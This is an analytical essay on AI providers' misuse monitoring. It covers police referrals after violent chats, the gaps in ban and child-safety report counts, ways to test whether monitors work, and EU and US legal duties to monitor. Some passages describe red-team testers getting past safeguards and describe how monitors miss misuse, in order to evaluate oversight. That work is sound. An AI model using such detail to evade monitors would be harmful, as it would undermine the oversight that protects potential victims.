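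If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, it is a serious objection, because an investigator who reads only the user's side can't tell whether he wrote "And then he kills the boy" in answer to "What happens in the next chapter?" or raised it himself. Providers should send both sides of any exchange they send, and a reviewer at the company should certainly have read both.

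The police mostly decide what happens after a referral. Officers who hear that someone is armed and planning to kill may arrive expecting a gunman. The person who opens the door may be suicidal or psychotic, or may not understand why the police have come, and fear can lead either side to make mistakes. A provider can reduce this danger by telling the police what it knows about the user's state of mind and what it has not checked. For example, "He has written that he owns a rifle" is more useful and more honest than "armed suspect".

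Distance makes this harder. A company in San Francisco can't know how the police in every country treat people in a mental health crisis, or what they do with a report that also reveals the user's religion or sexuality. In the Brazilian case, the information passed through two governments before it reached anyone who could respond in person. A referral that is reasonable in one country may be reckless in another, so a provider with worldwide users should decide in advance which countries it will not send referrals to.

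A wrongful ban does less damage than a wrongful referral, but it still harms someone who works with the system every day. Wrongful bans also tend to fall on particular groups, such as security engineers and toxicologists, whose ordinary work monitors will keep flagging. If a reviewer clears one of these users, the provider should record the decision so that she does not have to repeat the same appeal.

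### What the figure of 200 referrals leaves out

In the same October post, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and claimed that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo lists what is missing:

- the countries and agencies that received them
- how many concerned threats to specific people
- how many led to arrests or charges
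- the figures for earlier quarters
- the number of users or conversations they came from

One could add the number of cases in which investigators considered a referral and decided against it, the figure most relevant to Tumbler Ridge.

Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company has become more willing to refer users to the police since February. Some of the 200 referrals surely prevented attacks and others surely frightened harmless users, such as novelists, but the figure doesn't show how many did either. OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The farmer's 54 days in custody ended on 13 August, so if they were continuous, they began in June. In that case, OpenAI made the referral before the quarter that the figure covers.

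OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, or about 73 a quarter. OpenAI now seems to volunteer information about users to the authorities more often than governments demand to see what users wrote. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and one request can cover several accounts, but it matters to anyone who thinks a warrant is the main protection for a private conversation.

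(The 200 referrals evidently leave out reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI sent 126,597 of those in the same half-year to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house.)

When the police approach OpenAI first, its policy is to disclose user data only through valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Perhaps it had no matching account for some of the others. The same document lists how many requests of each type the company received, how many it granted and how many accounts were involved. OpenAI could publish an equivalent table for its own referrals to the police without identifying anybody.

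OpenAI has promised to publish a community safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports are meant to include "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figure, such as referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

### How certain a provider should be

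Some needless referrals are unavoidable, because investigators are predicting behaviour from text. A simple formula gives an idea of how many to accept. Let p be the probability that the user will attack someone, e the probability that a referral would prevent the attack, H the harm that the attack would do, and W the harm of referring someone harmless. A referral does more good than harm on average if

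p·e·H > (1 − p)·W

Suppose that a referral would prevent half of attacks, and that referring someone who would not have attacked does a hundredth as much harm as an attack. Then the provider should call the police once p, the probability that the person will attack, is above about 2%. If every case were exactly at that level, about 196 of every 200 people referred would not have attacked.

If a needless referral does a tenth as much harm as an attack, perhaps because innocent people spend weeks in custody, the threshold rises to about 17%. How the police treat harmless people therefore affects how many referrals a provider should make. A provider can reasonably make many more reports to a force that sends a trained officer to talk quietly with people than to one that breaks down their doors.

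These numbers are invented. The formula sets a lower threshold for worse possible attacks. If the attack would do ten times as much harm as in the first example, the threshold drops to 0.2%, or about 500 needless referrals for each real one. But e would then fall below one half, because police who receive hundreds of useless reports will stop reading them carefully and be less likely to act on the one that matters. The formula also leaves out people who stop confiding in a chatbot because of what they have read in the news.

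Nor can an investigator read a conversation and tell a 2% risk from a 17% risk. Structured criteria help by making different people look for the same things, but they don't produce a probability. I think the practical lesson is more modest, that a provider should expect most of its referrals to be about people who would not have attacked anyone, and should write each one accordingly. (British Columbia wants the Canadian government to set reporting thresholds for all AI companies, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026), and whoever sets them will face the same trade-off.)

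### A story that names a real place

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write a thriller about a school shooting. The school is invented at first, but he later gives it the name of a real school in a nearby town. The table shows the odds that he is planning an attack over four weeks, starting from the assumption that about one in 100,000 people who write such stories with a chatbot is planning one. The second column is a guess at how many times more often each new fact would appear with someone planning an attack than with a novelist. Each week's odds are the previous week's multiplied by that number.

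| What the reviewer learns | How much more common among planners | Odds of a real plan | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story is violent and the school is invented | | 1 to 100,000 | Dismiss the flag |
| The school now has a real name | 20 times | 1 to 5,000 | Read the surrounding chapters, leave the account open |
| He wants facts about the real building that the story does not need | 100 times | 1 to 50 | Refuse, and start an investigation |
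| He writes, outside the story, that he has a gun and hates someone at the school | 50 times | 1 to 1 | Inform the police |

In the second week, the name is a reason to look more closely, but not to act against him. Novelists often set books in real towns, and may have gone to school there. The reviewer's main task is to find out whether he is still writing a book. She should also be able to see the flag from the first week. If the provider deletes dismissed flags too quickly, each reviewer has to start over without knowing that the school was originally invented.

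The third week is harder. Since the novel doesn't need accurate facts about the building, the chatbot can refuse to supply them and offer to invent the details. Most writers would accept the invented version, perhaps reluctantly. If he insists that the details must be true, investigators have more reason to worry, although some novelists are pedantic about research.

OpenAI might pause his account at this point. A ban would be premature because he may have done nothing wrong, and if he is dangerous, it would cut off the best source of evidence. Investigators could search his other conversations for the same school or for a grievance against someone there. Such a large intrusion is hard to justify on the name alone, but it seems proportionate at odds of 1 to 50. If they find that he is under 18 and has linked his account to a parent's, that parent might be the right person to tell first.

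By the fourth week, the messages that matter are no longer fiction. He has named a place and a weapon and has a motive, but he has set no date. OpenAI's April criteria would allow a referral without a date, and an investigator who waited for one may never see it in the chat. The odds in the table are still only even, and they depend on the doubtful assumption that each new fact is independent of the others. A man obsessed with one school might well produce all of them without planning anything. But even odds are far above any threshold in the examples, so the provider should inform the police.

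The decision would be different if he had written that he wanted to die and had shown no anger towards anyone else. The chatbot should then direct him to crisis support, and the company should consider alerting his trusted contact if he has named one. The company may still need to call the police if he is in immediate danger, but it should describe him to them as someone who needs help.

Any referral the provider sends should include the chatbot's side of the conversation and explain that the conversation began as a thriller. If the police find that the user is a harmless novelist who has a rifle licence and an old grudge, he can appeal against the ban and send his manuscript. The provider should restore his account and tell every agency that received the referral about the outcome. Otherwise the report may still be on file the next time an officer looks up his name.

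## Testing whether the monitoring reduces harm

Suppose a monitor flags a man who wants his former partner's address, and the provider bans him. The ban makes her safer only if he stops looking. He may open a second account or buy the address from a website that sells personal records, and the provider's statistics will still show one more ban. Testing whether monitoring works therefore requires answering three questions, each with its own fraction.

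| Question | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor flag what it should? | Real cases it flagged | All real cases on the service |
| Does the response stop the user? | Users who gave up the misuse after a warning or ban | All users who received one |
| Does less harm occur? | Harm with the monitoring | Harm there would have been without it |

Laboratory tests measure the first fraction, recall, only for the conversations in the test. Providers publish almost nothing on the other two. They mostly publish counts of reports and bans, without the denominators for any of the fractions.

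### Counts without a denominator

OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. The increase could be good or bad news.

To see why, suppose each report covers one incident and there were 150,000 incidents in the first half of 2025, of which OpenAI found half. If detection then improved to 84% and the number of incidents stayed the same, reports would rise to about 126,600 and undetected incidents would fall from 75,000 to 23,400. But if OpenAI still found only half and incidents rose to 253,000, it would send the same number of reports while undetected incidents rose to about 126,600.

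OpenAI says that it may send several reports about the same user or file and that the total includes follow-up reports on the worst cases, so the total is not a count of incidents.

Anthropic (2026) sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, about an eighth of OpenAI's total. Far more people use ChatGPT, so the difference doesn't show that Claude is safer or that OpenAI is more vigilant. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching the hashes of known images, so they are mostly evidence of what people upload rather than of what Claude helps them do. (The three categories that Anthropic lists add up to 254 fewer than its total, and it doesn't explain the difference.) Google also publishes its reports but doesn't specify how many are related to AI, so they can't be used to compare AI products, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

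NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. Amazon AI Services sent over 1.1 million of them after finding possible abuse material in training data. None of Amazon's reports included information that could lead the police to an offender or a victim. Removing the material was presumably worthwhile, but a ranking by number of reports would put Amazon far ahead of companies whose reports the police could use.

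Excluding Amazon's reports, over 182,000 reports concerned offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) adds that in about 145,000 of these, users were altering existing abuse files with AI tools. NCMEC also lists companies, including Character Technologies and X.AI, for which most reports lacked enough information to locate the offence, though it says that Amazon and X.AI improved in early 2026. Poor reports can do damage because false leads take up investigators' time (The Washington Times, 2026), so a provider could double its reports and leave children slightly worse off.

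Counts of bans have similar problems. The table compares figures from Anthropic (2025) with its latest ones.

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 4.2 | 10.6 |

The newer total can include people who used Claude from an unsupported country or broke the commercial terms, so it is a poor measure of how many dangerous users Anthropic stopped. The share of successful appeals has more than doubled, either because Anthropic made more mistakes or because it became more willing to admit them.

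Anthropic reversed 0.4% of its bans, but over 96% of banned users never appealed, so the reversal rate doesn't measure how many bans were wrong. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much lower, because someone running many fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

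Companies also count their actions differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can produce several actions, that OpenAI reports warnings under suspensions, and that the data may not be comparable across services or periods. Rijo found no baseline for OpenAI's police referrals, so those are hard to interpret too.

### Finding the missing numbers

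A provider can estimate recall by planting test cases. Contractors write realistic examples of misuse and run them through ordinary accounts, and the provider counts how many its monitor flags and how many its reviewers act on. If the reviewers don't know which cases are tests, the exercise also tests their judgement. Somebody has to make sure that planted threats never reach the police. The contractors can only plant misuse they have thought of, so the estimate will probably be too high.

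A company can also use outside tips to estimate how much misuse its monitor misses, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the monitor finds 80 fraudulent accounts in a month, and other companies independently identify 50, of which the monitor had already found 20. The monitor's recall may then be about 40% (20 of 50), which implies roughly 200 fraudulent accounts in total. But if the monitor and the other companies both tend to catch careless fraudsters, the real total is higher.

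A provider could test whether bans stop people by publishing the share of banned users who return within, say, 90 days. But a provider that is bad at linking accounts will report too low a rate. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, for example, OpenAI would have counted the attacker as a user who had not returned, because it had not linked the attacker's new account to the banned one.

For minor breaches, an experiment would be more reliable. The provider could randomly give some users a warning and others a short suspension, then compare how many in each group repeat the breach. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Knowing which of these messages work would be useful, but random assignment would be indefensible if it meant leaving a child in danger.

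OpenAI has promised that its first community safety report will cover how effective its safeguards are, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). Estimates of recall (the share of misuse that monitoring detects) and of the share of banned users who return would be much better evidence of effectiveness than another count of bans.

### A safety case for misuse

Nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened without safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help an amateur cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. It assumes the amateur has little relevant experience and less than $30,000,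 and it counts only attempts that take more than two weeks.

The developer combines refusals, monitors, identity checks, bans and reports to the police, and estimates what they achieve together:

1. **The risk without the system.** Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage a success would do.
2. **The risk with an unprotected system.** The developer tests what the model can do when it refuses nothing, and the experts estimate how much that would improve an amateur's chances.
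3. **The effort that safeguards add.** Paid testers try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, while the developer records how long this takes them.
4. **The remaining increase in risk.** The developer adds that time to the amateur's task, calculates the risk again and subtracts the risk from the first step.
5. **The promise to respond.** Testing continues after release, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated increase crosses a threshold.

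The calculation for each situation has the form

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts, short and long. (The paper's formula for the risk without the system contains the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently a misprint.)

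Safeguards reduce the risk by using up attackers' time. Suppose an amateur needs 60 days to reach a 1% chance of success with an unprotected system, and getting past the safeguards adds 40 days, for a total of 100. If 30 in every 100 amateurs would persist for 60 days but only 10 would persist for 100, the safeguards cut the number who reach a 1% chance from 30 to 10.

The test counts a ban as lost time. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but lets them continue and adds a time penalty based on a separate test of how long it takes to regain access. This partly shows whether a ban stops anyone. Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be more skilled than the amateurs they represent and well paid for success. They also want testers to hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find a problem that delays the product.

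The developer allows itself one month to respond, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly failed completely, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attempts already under way needed time to succeed. One month was therefore fast enough in that example, but it would be far too slow for a harm that someone could carry out in a weekend.

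The AI Security Institute, a British government body that helped write the proposal, describes it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one path among several. Later research uses parts of the approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the proposal, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk AI adds in nine cyberattack scenarios. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would occur anyway.

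No provider appears to have published a completed safety case of this kind for a system in public use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and covers model training rather than misuse by customers.

### Working through the numbers

In the following example, all the numbers are invented, and the provider's threshold is an increase of 0.10 successful attacks a year.

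| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 100 | 0.10% | 0.10 | |
| Unprotected system | 120 | 0.50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Protected system | 120 | 0.15% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Protected system after the safeguards weaken | 120 | 0.25% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

With its original safeguards, the provider stays below the threshold. The safeguards prevent 0.42 attacks a year compared with an unprotected system, but the product still adds 0.08 a year compared with no system at all. A company will presumably publicize the reduction, even though the people at risk have more reason to care about the increase.

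If testers then find that the chance of success has risen to 0.25%, the increase is 0.20, and the provider must act. Suppose the threshold applies to the total over a year. If the provider restores the original safeguards after one month, the increase for the year is 11/12 × 0.08 + 1/12 × 0.20, or 0.09. If the provider takes three months, the increase is 0.11 and it misses its target.

The example follows the model of Clymer and colleagues, except that they assume a fixed number of attempts and here the system attracts 20 more. If the number stayed at 100, the protected system would add only 0.05, so a provider that ignored the extra attempts would underestimate the increase by more than a third.

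The provider can't depend on actual attacks to learn that its safeguards have weakened. If successful attacks occur independently, the chance of a year without any is about 84% when the expected number is 0.18, and 74% when it is 0.30. A year without a successful attack is likely in both cases, so the provider has to rely on its testers.

### Guesses and harms that don't fit

Most of the inputs are expert guesses, and the margin in the example is small. The increase reaches the threshold once the chance of success rises from 0.15% to about 0.167%, a difference no expert could detect. If there are twice as many attempts as estimated in every situation, the original increase is 0.16, and the provider was over its threshold from the first day.

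Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is usually more useful than none. That seems right if the provider publishes a range of results and shows which guesses affect them most. If plausible guesses could put the result on either side of the threshold, the provider shouldn't treat the safety case as permission to release the system. Assuming the worst about every input also causes problems, because people will eventually ignore a provider that keeps raising the alarm over small risks.

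The method also suits only some kinds of misuse. Clymer and colleagues say it is hard to apply when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. A stalker needs only one correct address and can use it the same evening. Making his task take 40 days longer would help protect the victim, but discovering the problem within a month would be too late.

For common harms such as fraud, a provider may be able to measure the effect more directly by introducing a new monitor in some randomly chosen regions first, then comparing scam losses there with losses elsewhere. Banks and messaging companies would have to supply the figures, since the provider doesn't see the payments. The effect would still be hard to measure if the provider's tools account for only a small share of scams.

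### Users who move to another model

If a provider bans 100 scammers and 70 of them switch to another model and carry on as before, the provider has removed all 100 from its own service, but victims benefit only from the 30 who gave up. This kind of switching has happened with Mali's interception platform, which still runs after Anthropic's ban, using a different model.

A provider's safety case can look stronger because another company releases an unprotected model. Suppose that release raises the risk without the first provider's system from 0.10 to 0.16 attacks a year, while the risk with the system stays at 0.18. The system's apparent contribution then falls from 0.08 to 0.02, although nobody is safer. The provider could even let its safeguards weaken until the total risk reached 0.26 and still meet its threshold.

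OpenAI acknowledges the first part of this problem in its safety framework. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI says that a competitor without comparable safeguards could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards achieve. To avoid a race to the bottom, it says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. This is better than matching the competitor, but being more protective than a company with no safeguards is a low standard.

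If two equally capable models have no safeguards, each company can argue that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because users would switch to the other. Both companies can be right even if the two models together do a great deal of harm. A regulator therefore needs an estimate of the total risk as well as each company's contribution.

A ban can still reduce harm when the user moves to another model, because that model may be worse at the task or refuse more often, and setting up again takes time. But a provider that claims to have reduced harm should estimate how many banned users moved rather than count every ban as a scam prevented.

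### Harm that never becomes known

Victims can't report harms they don't know about, and even someone who realises that a stalker has found her may never learn that a chatbot helped. Of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received in 2025, about 5,700 came directly from victims. Companies sent nearly all the rest, so most of what NCMEC learns depends on what companies look for and what they choose or are required to report.

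A change in reporting law can look like a change in the amount of harm. In 2023, online platforms sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking. A 2024 law made reporting it mandatory, and in 2025 they sent 105,877. NCMEC attributes the rise to the law and considers the newer figure more realistic. Someone who judged a safety programme by these reports would mistake the increase in reporting for a twelvefold increase in trafficking.

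The same problem affects an AI provider that starts looking for stalking. Its recorded cases will jump from almost none, and it will seem worse than a competitor that has never looked. Surveys of victims would help, as would police forces and shelters recording whether an abuser had used AI. The main advantage of these sources is that they don't depend on the provider's own monitor, though none would find every victim.

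### What outside testers need to see

A provider that tests its own monitoring has an obvious interest in the result. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends involving third parties, either to gather evidence or to assess the provider's. Its five steps might work out as follows for a face recognition service that bans tracking protesters:

1. **State the requirement.** The provider turns "customers may not identify demonstrators" into "our safeguards must prevent customers from identifying demonstrators", and says which customers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
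2. **List the safeguards.** Some act on requests, some keep dangerous customers off the service, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include adversarial testing, results on existing collections of requests, and automated tests.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** A safeguard that worked at release may stop working as people find ways around it.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The provider writes down its reasons, shows them to relevant outsiders and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

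These steps are sensible, but the institute wrote them mainly for safeguards that stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions. In the protest case, a march's organisers and a hostile employer can receive the same accurate names. Testers should therefore send the same photographs from two accounts that differ only in their surrounding behaviour, one acting like an organiser and the other like the employer, and check whether the provider stops only the employer.

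To assess the whole process, outside testers would need access to:

- the detailed usage policy, the monitors in actual use and the thresholds for a flag
- a sample of dismissed flags as well as the ones that led to a ban
- the time between each flag, the review and the response
- the method for linking accounts, and how often banned users return
- the estimates and assumptions behind any claim that harm has fallen

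Most dismissed flags will be innocent people's conversations, so testers can use planted cases in place of some of them. They could read a small sample of the rest on the provider's premises, with names removed and no copies allowed.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders this sort of access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site and rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. They are more demanding than inviting outsiders to try the public chatbot, which would leave the testers guessing what happened after a flag.

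Publication rules matter because a provider has good reason to delay details that would help people evade its monitors, but may also want to delay results that embarrass it. The testers could agree to withhold the technical details of a weakness until the provider has fixed it, but keep the right to disclose on a fixed date that the weakness exists and how serious it is.

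## Assigning the duty to monitor in law and policy

A company that never checks whether customers misuse its AI system usually breaks no law. It may have to monitor how well the system performs, and it may have to report a disaster once it learns of one, but very few rules require it to look for misuse. If a company has to report only what it knows, it can reduce its duties by not checking for misuse.

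The table covers the main laws, the EU's voluntary code of practice and a Canadian bill. In the EU's AI Act, a "high-risk" system is usually one intended for a sensitive use that the Act lists, such as education, justice or recognising faces at a distance. A model with "systemic risk" is roughly one of the most capable on the market.

| Law or code | Must the company monitor performance? | Must it look for misuse? | What must it report? | Applies from |
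|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73** (providers of high-risk systems) | Yes | No, though performance data may reveal some | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |
| **EU AI Act, Article 26** (deployers of high-risk systems) | Yes, following the provider's instructions | Only indirectly | Risks and serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
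| **EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice** (models with systemic risk) | Yes, where it affects systemic risk | Partly, for large-scale harms | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **California's SB 53** | No | No, but a large developer must follow its own published plan | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | January 2026 |
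| **New York's RAISE Act** | No | No | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | No | No, but annual audits begin in 2028 | Critical safety incidents | January 2027 |
| **US child protection law** | No | No, and the statute says so | Apparent child sexual exploitation that the company knows about | Already in force |
| **Canada's Bill C-34** | No | Partly, through a duty to reduce the risk of harm | No duty to tell the police about violent content | Not yet law |

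### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance after release, and to check that the systems still meet the AI Act's technical requirements. These include accuracy and resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a weakness to change how the system behaves. A provider could meet both requirements and still serve a customer who has a valid account and uses the accurate names it receives to track protesters.

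If the customer is a police force, the provider may see even less, because Article 72 does not cover the police's sensitive operational data. There are good reasons to keep lists of suspects from a software company, but the same records would show whether the police were looking for a murderer or for everyone who attended a march.

Providers must also report serious incidents. According to the recital republished on Springlex, a website of EU law, these are incidents and malfunctions that cause death or serious damage to health, disrupt critical infrastructure, breach EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or seriously damage property or the environment. Tracking protesters might count as a breach of their rights even if every match was correct. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days to report, or ten after a death and two after a widespread infringement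 or damage to critical infrastructure. However, these periods start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, which may never happen if neither is looking for misuse.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties should work for an employer whose recruitment software starts rejecting everyone over 50. They work badly when the deployer misuses the system, because the deployer would have to report itself.

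Article 26 has a stricter rule for police who search recorded footage for a face, and it is the Act's clearest restriction on the kind of search in the protest case. Police need approval from a court or similar authority within 48 hours at the latest, except when first identifying a suspect from verifiable facts about the offence. They may never search without a link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. The police, not the company that supplied the software, must document each use and send regulators an annual report.

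Deployers do not have to do any of this yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk rules through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026, because they are in a different chapter, which the amended dates in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* do not postpone. But they do not seem to cover any systems yet, since the rules that define a high-risk system are not in force.

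Deadlines for older systems are even later. If a police force buys face recognition software before December 2027, the force and its supplier may have until August 2030 to comply, unless the software's design changes significantly.

### The most capable models

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act addresses misuse at the deployment stage "only indirectly". Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only as far as they can reduce the risk through design or technical information. Deployers mainly have to follow the provider's instructions. Companies whose models pose systemic risk have the most demanding duties.

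These companies must assess and reduce systemic risks, and must "keep track of" and report serious incidents, according to the text in Mishcon's *Article 55*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how these providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can do this. They can comply with the Act in other ways, but most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

The code is the closest thing Europe has to a duty to look for misuse. Signatories must monitor their models' capabilities and effects after release. The code lists eleven example methods, including collecting information about breaches of a model's use restrictions, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and searching public forums and known malware for patterns of use. It also lists monitoring of inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. But signatories only have to consider the example methods, so a company could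 probably choose others and never count how many customers break its usage policy.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also assess other risks that are large enough to be systemic. A coordinated scam network could qualify, but one man's search for his former partner's address almost certainly would not.

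Under the incident rules, a signatory has two days to report a model's part in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. It must update the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is over, and keep its records for at least five years. It must also review police reports, news coverage and social media for incidents, so it can't rely only on what its own monitor flags.

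Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough for agents. Filters and refusals work best when a user makes one obviously harmful request, and less well when an agent completes a harmful task through many ordinary steps. Outside evaluations at fixed intervals may also miss misuse that develops slowly. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the companies that supply the models have the most power to prevent misuse, since they decide who gets access. But these companies often can't see what their customers have built, so the company with the strongest legal duty may not know that it is supplying 20 fake dating apps.

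Their reading of the Act seems right. The code could still be quite effective if the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, insists on good monitoring. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Outsiders will find it hard to judge what these dialogues achieve.

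### American laws on reporting

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The plan must cover how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, but the law does not specify any monitoring. It does require developers to follow their own plans, so how much monitoring a developer must do depends on what it has promised. A company that promises to scan for requests about biological weapons and then stops has probably broken the law.

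SB 53 also sets a very high threshold for harm. A catastrophic risk under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Tumbler Ridge attack left 35 victims dead or wounded, and the kinds of incident covered do not include conversations with a chatbot about guns. The law would probably not have required OpenAI to report anything before or after the attack.

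New York's RAISE Act is similar but will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers to report a critical safety incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which no other state required when the bill became law. The auditors could check whether a developer's monitors work, but they might confirm only that the developer has followed its own plan.

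Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual exploitation offences to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of them. Providers do not have to monitor users or search for such material. For the largest companies, fines can reach $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report.

Congress leaves searches by providers voluntary because this makes the results easier to use in court. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own initiative. If Congress ordered every provider to search, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as government agents without a warrant, and a court might exclude the evidence.

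Companies have no duty to search for child sexual abuse material, but their voluntary searches have produced millions of reports a year. They have reason to search because the material is illegal to possess and no company wants a reputation for tolerating it, and they can find many files by matching them against known copies. They have less reason to look for stalking, which damages their reputation less and is harder to recognise.

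### A duty to warn

The *Tarasoff* ruling concerned a patient who in 1969 told his psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other reasonable steps. The state later narrowed therapists' liability to serious threats of physical violence against reasonably identifiable victims.

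The argument for a similar duty on AI providers goes roughly like this:

1. A company that has good reason to believe a user will seriously hurt someone, and can warn people at little cost, should do so.
2. Providers sometimes have such reason, because users describe their plans and employees read them.
3. If the decision is left to each company, the victim's safety depends on which chatbot the attacker happened to use.
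4. So the law should set a common duty to warn.

The third premise is the strongest. OpenAI and Anthropic already refer some users to the police, so a law would mainly make the standard public and apply it to their competitors. It could also protect companies from lawsuits over good-faith reports.

The comparison with therapists is weaker on the second premise. A therapist has met the patient, knows his history and can ask him what he meant, whereas a reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript and may not know whether she is reading a threat or part of a novel. She would also struggle to warn the intended victim, who may appear in the conversation only as "my sister". In most cases she could only call the police, as the psychologist in Tarasoff did.

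Therapists' experience also suggests that a duty to warn can have bad side effects. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states over time and estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws increased homicides by about 5%. Perhaps dangerous patients stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists avoided treating them. This is one study of a rare crime, and states differ in many other ways, so the exact figure deserves little confidence. Chatbots also don't treat people the way therapists do, so less may be lost if a user stops confiding in one. The result is still a reason not to assume a duty to warn would save lives.

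The effect of a duty to warn depends on whether it covers only what a company knows or also what it should have known. If it covers only actual knowledge, a company can avoid it by not letting employees read flagged conversations. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a duty over the Tumbler Ridge account because its staff had read the conversations, but a competitor with no reviewers would not have. If the duty also covers what a company should have known, every provider has to monitor all its users to protect itself from liability.

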